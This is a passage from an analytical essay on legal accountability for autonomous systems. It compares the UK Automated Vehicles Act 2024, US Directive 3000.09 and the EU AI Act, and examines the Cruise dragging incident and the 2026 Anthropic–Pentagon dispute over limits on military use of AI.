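Records are of little use to the public if the company alone decides who sees them. The duty to report should therefore apply whether or not the company thinks it was at fault, and should cover what the vehicle did after a collision as well as before. The Department for Transport explains that the planned United Nations regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report on how they perform. Cockburn would go further and let regulators presume against the company when evidence is missing. This would remove the advantage of keeping poor records, although it could be harsh on a small operator whose recorder burned in the crash.

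Someone also has to be able to act quickly on a report. Suppose a faulty update makes the shuttles hit someone once in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 running 12 hours a day would hit someone about every eight days, so a manager who waited a fortnight for a full investigation should expect one or two more people to be hit. The person with the power to stop the fleet should not also be responsible for its revenue. The order to stop also needs to be designed to avoid a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan. Each shuttle could finish its trip and then stay at the stop.

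The last requirement is a remedy for people who are harmed. The child's parents would struggle to prove that a neural network was defective, especially against a company that held all the evidence. Cockburn suggests specialised bodies, modelled on employment tribunals, with their own technical experts and the power to compel disclosure. These bodies could order a company to correct or withdraw a system as well as pay damages, which would help protect others who cross the same street.

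### Three legal designs

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each made some of these requirements binding, but their rules cover different systems and differ on whether a human should be involved.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for driving away from the person in the vehicle. The transport secretary can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if a company serves as its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, which gives its operational design domain legal force.

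In a vehicle that may sometimes hand control back, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, that person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. The immunity ends if the vehicle asks the person to take over and the allotted time runs out. But the vehicle must still cope safely if nobody responds, and if it fails to, the person keeps the immunity for any offence that results. This division is sensible because people are bad at monitoring machines. The user-in-charge still answers for other things a driver would, such as leaving the car somewhere illegal.

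The shuttle has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator would oversee its journeys as well. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the operator keeps the vehicle roadworthy and deals with incidents such as breakdowns. Running a vehicle with neither a driver nor such oversight is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

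Parliament dealt with the responsibility gap by defining a "traffic infraction" as anything a vehicle does that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Officials assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so nobody has to work out what the software "intended". After an infraction, the government can fine the company, order it to prevent a repetition, or suspend the authorisation. It can also suspend on suspicion while it investigates. The weakness is that a vehicle can kill someone while driving lawfully. The shuttle that hit the child might have committed no infraction, and officials would then have to show that it no longer met the safety standard or had breached some other requirement.

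Separate inspectors can investigate an incident to find its cause, but they may not assign blame. The UK government compares them to the existing investigators of air and rail accidents. They can require the police to let them see evidence and interview a witness first. People may answer more frankly when investigators aren't seeking to punish anyone, but companies may still be guarded because the Act allows the inspectors' reports to include findings from which a reader could infer blame.

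CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's account of the legislation, points to the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 for compensating injured people. Under the 2018 Act, the vehicle's insurer pays people hurt by a vehicle that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The child's parents would not have to prove a software defect. The 2024 Act adds "redress notices", which can make a company compensate road users even for annoyance. Road users include people carrying out statutory duties, so this might extend to an ambulance crew stuck behind a stalled shuttle.

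Some questions of authority are still in dispute. To run driverless taxis in London, companies need a government permit and Transport for London's consent, but Transport for London has no say over testing. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London to license driverless taxis, as it does ordinary ones. Londoners will probably complain to the city about blocked bus lanes, which is an argument for the committee's view. A company might reply that separate rules in every city would be unworkable. Much of the detail awaits secondary legislation, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

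US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, keeps responsibility for autonomous weapons with people. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often read it that way. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against what kind of target.

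Developers must test these weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further instructions. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must use it with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

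This answers part of Sparrow's argument, because the officials who sign the reviews take responsibility for a known level of risk. But the directive does not define "appropriate", and it offers nothing to a civilian injured by mistake. Fasano and Silva add that the department's processes still lack structured methods for writing and testing limits on what an autonomous system may do, so the required tests may have gaps where testing matters most. The department can also rewrite the directive, although Congress has required it to report any changes.

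The EU's AI Act relies most heavily on a human overseer. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep automatic logs for at least six months. Developers must report serious incidents, within ten days if someone has died. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

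Cockburn supports the requirement for competent overseers but thinks it will be hard to meet, because the main difficulties of oversight have changed little since programmable control systems arrived in the 1970s. The Act requires designers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much, but awareness does little to correct that tendency in someone who has watched a system work correctly for months. Oversight is more likely to work where a person has time to think, as when an official reviews a decision about someone's benefits.

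These duties have not taken effect yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Military systems are exempt. Most of the Act's requirements also do not apply directly to road vehicles, which the EU regulates through vehicle-approval law. If the hospital were in Germany, the Act would probably cover AI that kept the traffic lights safe, but not the shuttle.

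| | Automated Vehicles Act | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The authorised company and, with nobody in charge aboard, a licensed operator | Commanders, operators and the officials who approve the weapon | The developer and the organisation using the system |
| Human role during operation | None needed while the vehicle drives itself | "Appropriate" judgement over force | A competent person who can override or stop it |
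| Power to stop | The transport secretary can suspend on suspicion | Operators can deactivate the weapon | The overseer can stop the system, and regulators can order its withdrawal |
| Remedy for those harmed | Insurers pay; redress notices | None in the directive | Mostly in other laws |

A separate EU directive on product liability fills part of the last gap. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose evidence. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. The European Commission also proposed special liability rules for AI, but abandoned them in 2025.

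The British design suits the shuttle best because it does not rely on a person to catch errors within a second or two, though it does require the company to tell the regulator the truth.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

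Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact instead of staying where it was. One of its cameras could still see part of the woman's body, but the software had stopped tracking her. Pulling over is normally a sound minimal-risk manoeuvre, but here it added to her injuries because the software had not detected that she was underneath the car.

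Cruise's staff learned about the dragging within hours. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response. That day the company held video calls with the mayor's office, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Its staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Internet trouble probably stopped the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company showed journalists a clip that ended before the car started moving again. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

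The DMV learned from another agency about the second movement and obtained the full video about ten days after its meeting with Cruise. It then suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits; two days later Cruise halts driverless operations nationwide |
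| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision; its chief executive resigns |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine senior staff and cuts about a quarter of its workforce |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission approves a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
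| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxi business |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees intended to deceive. Cruise's later admission to federal prosecutors is hard to reconcile with the most charitable reading of that finding. Still, the failure did not require an outright lie, because everyone on the calls left the worst fact for someone else to mention.

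The second failure mattered as much as the first because regulators act on what they know. If the car had simply braked and stopped, the main lesson of the crash would have been about the human driver who caused it. The dragging revealed a fault that every car in the fleet shared. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so the danger during the three weeks before the suspension was probably small. But regulators could not know that, and after catching Cruise leaving out the most important fact about one crash, they had reason to doubt its reports on all the others and the safety record it compiled.

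The fines came to about $2.1 million, but the loss of the permits and of public trust cost General Motors far more, because it had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. The cover-up alone does not explain the closure, since General Motors also cited the time and money it would need in an increasingly competitive market.

The UK Parliament has made this kind of omission much riskier for individuals. Under the 2024 Act, a company commits an offence if it fails to supply required information that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely its vehicles drive. Prosecutors need not prove that the company intended to deceive, but it can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. Regulations can require the company to name a consenting person as responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless they took all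 reasonable precautions themselves, and faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

At Cruise, a named person would have had a strong personal reason to interrupt the video call and describe the dragging. But the threat of prosecution might also make staff cautious about putting their worries in writing. The Act partly allows for this. If investigators compel someone to make a statement, prosecutors generally cannot use it against that person, except in cases about false or withheld information and a few similar offences.

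### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of who may set the limits on a system. Anthropic had been supplying its AI model Claude to the US Department of Defense, now also known as the Department of War, including on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

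Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on autonomous weapons in a public statement on 26 February. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a human. Amodei added that the safeguards such weapons need do not yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability but the department had not accepted. Amodei also acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

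The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance, which is illegal, but that it would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. On this view, existing law and policy already set the limits, and the people who enforce them answer to an elected government. A supplier's veto could also leave soldiers without a system they need at a critical moment, if a contractor and a commander disagreed about what counted as "fully autonomous".

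About an hour before the 27 February deadline, with no agreement reached, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

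OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. The contract language it published allows all lawful uses, but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said citing that version would hold its models to the standards in force at signing, even if the department later relaxed them. The protection still depends on the directive, which does not always require a human to approve an attack.

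On reliability, Anthropic's warning deserves considerable weight. When a manufacturer loses business by declaring its product unfit for a use, it gives strong reason to doubt any safety case that depends on that product. In Matthias's terms, the manufacturer has refused to write an operating manual for that use, and a commander who went ahead anyway would have little excuse if the weapon failed. But Anthropic published no failure rate for selecting targets, so outsiders could not check how far short its models fell or tell when they had improved enough.

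The department has the better claim to decide how to conduct operations, since it has the legal authority and answers to Congress and the courts. But a company does not have to sell its product for every lawful purpose, just as the shuttle's manufacturer does not have to let an operator run it in snow. If the department disagreed about reliability, it could have commissioned tests and published a standard. Showing that a model picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements would take about 3,000 realistic trials without an error, and the result would hold only until the enemy changed tactics or the developer updated the model.
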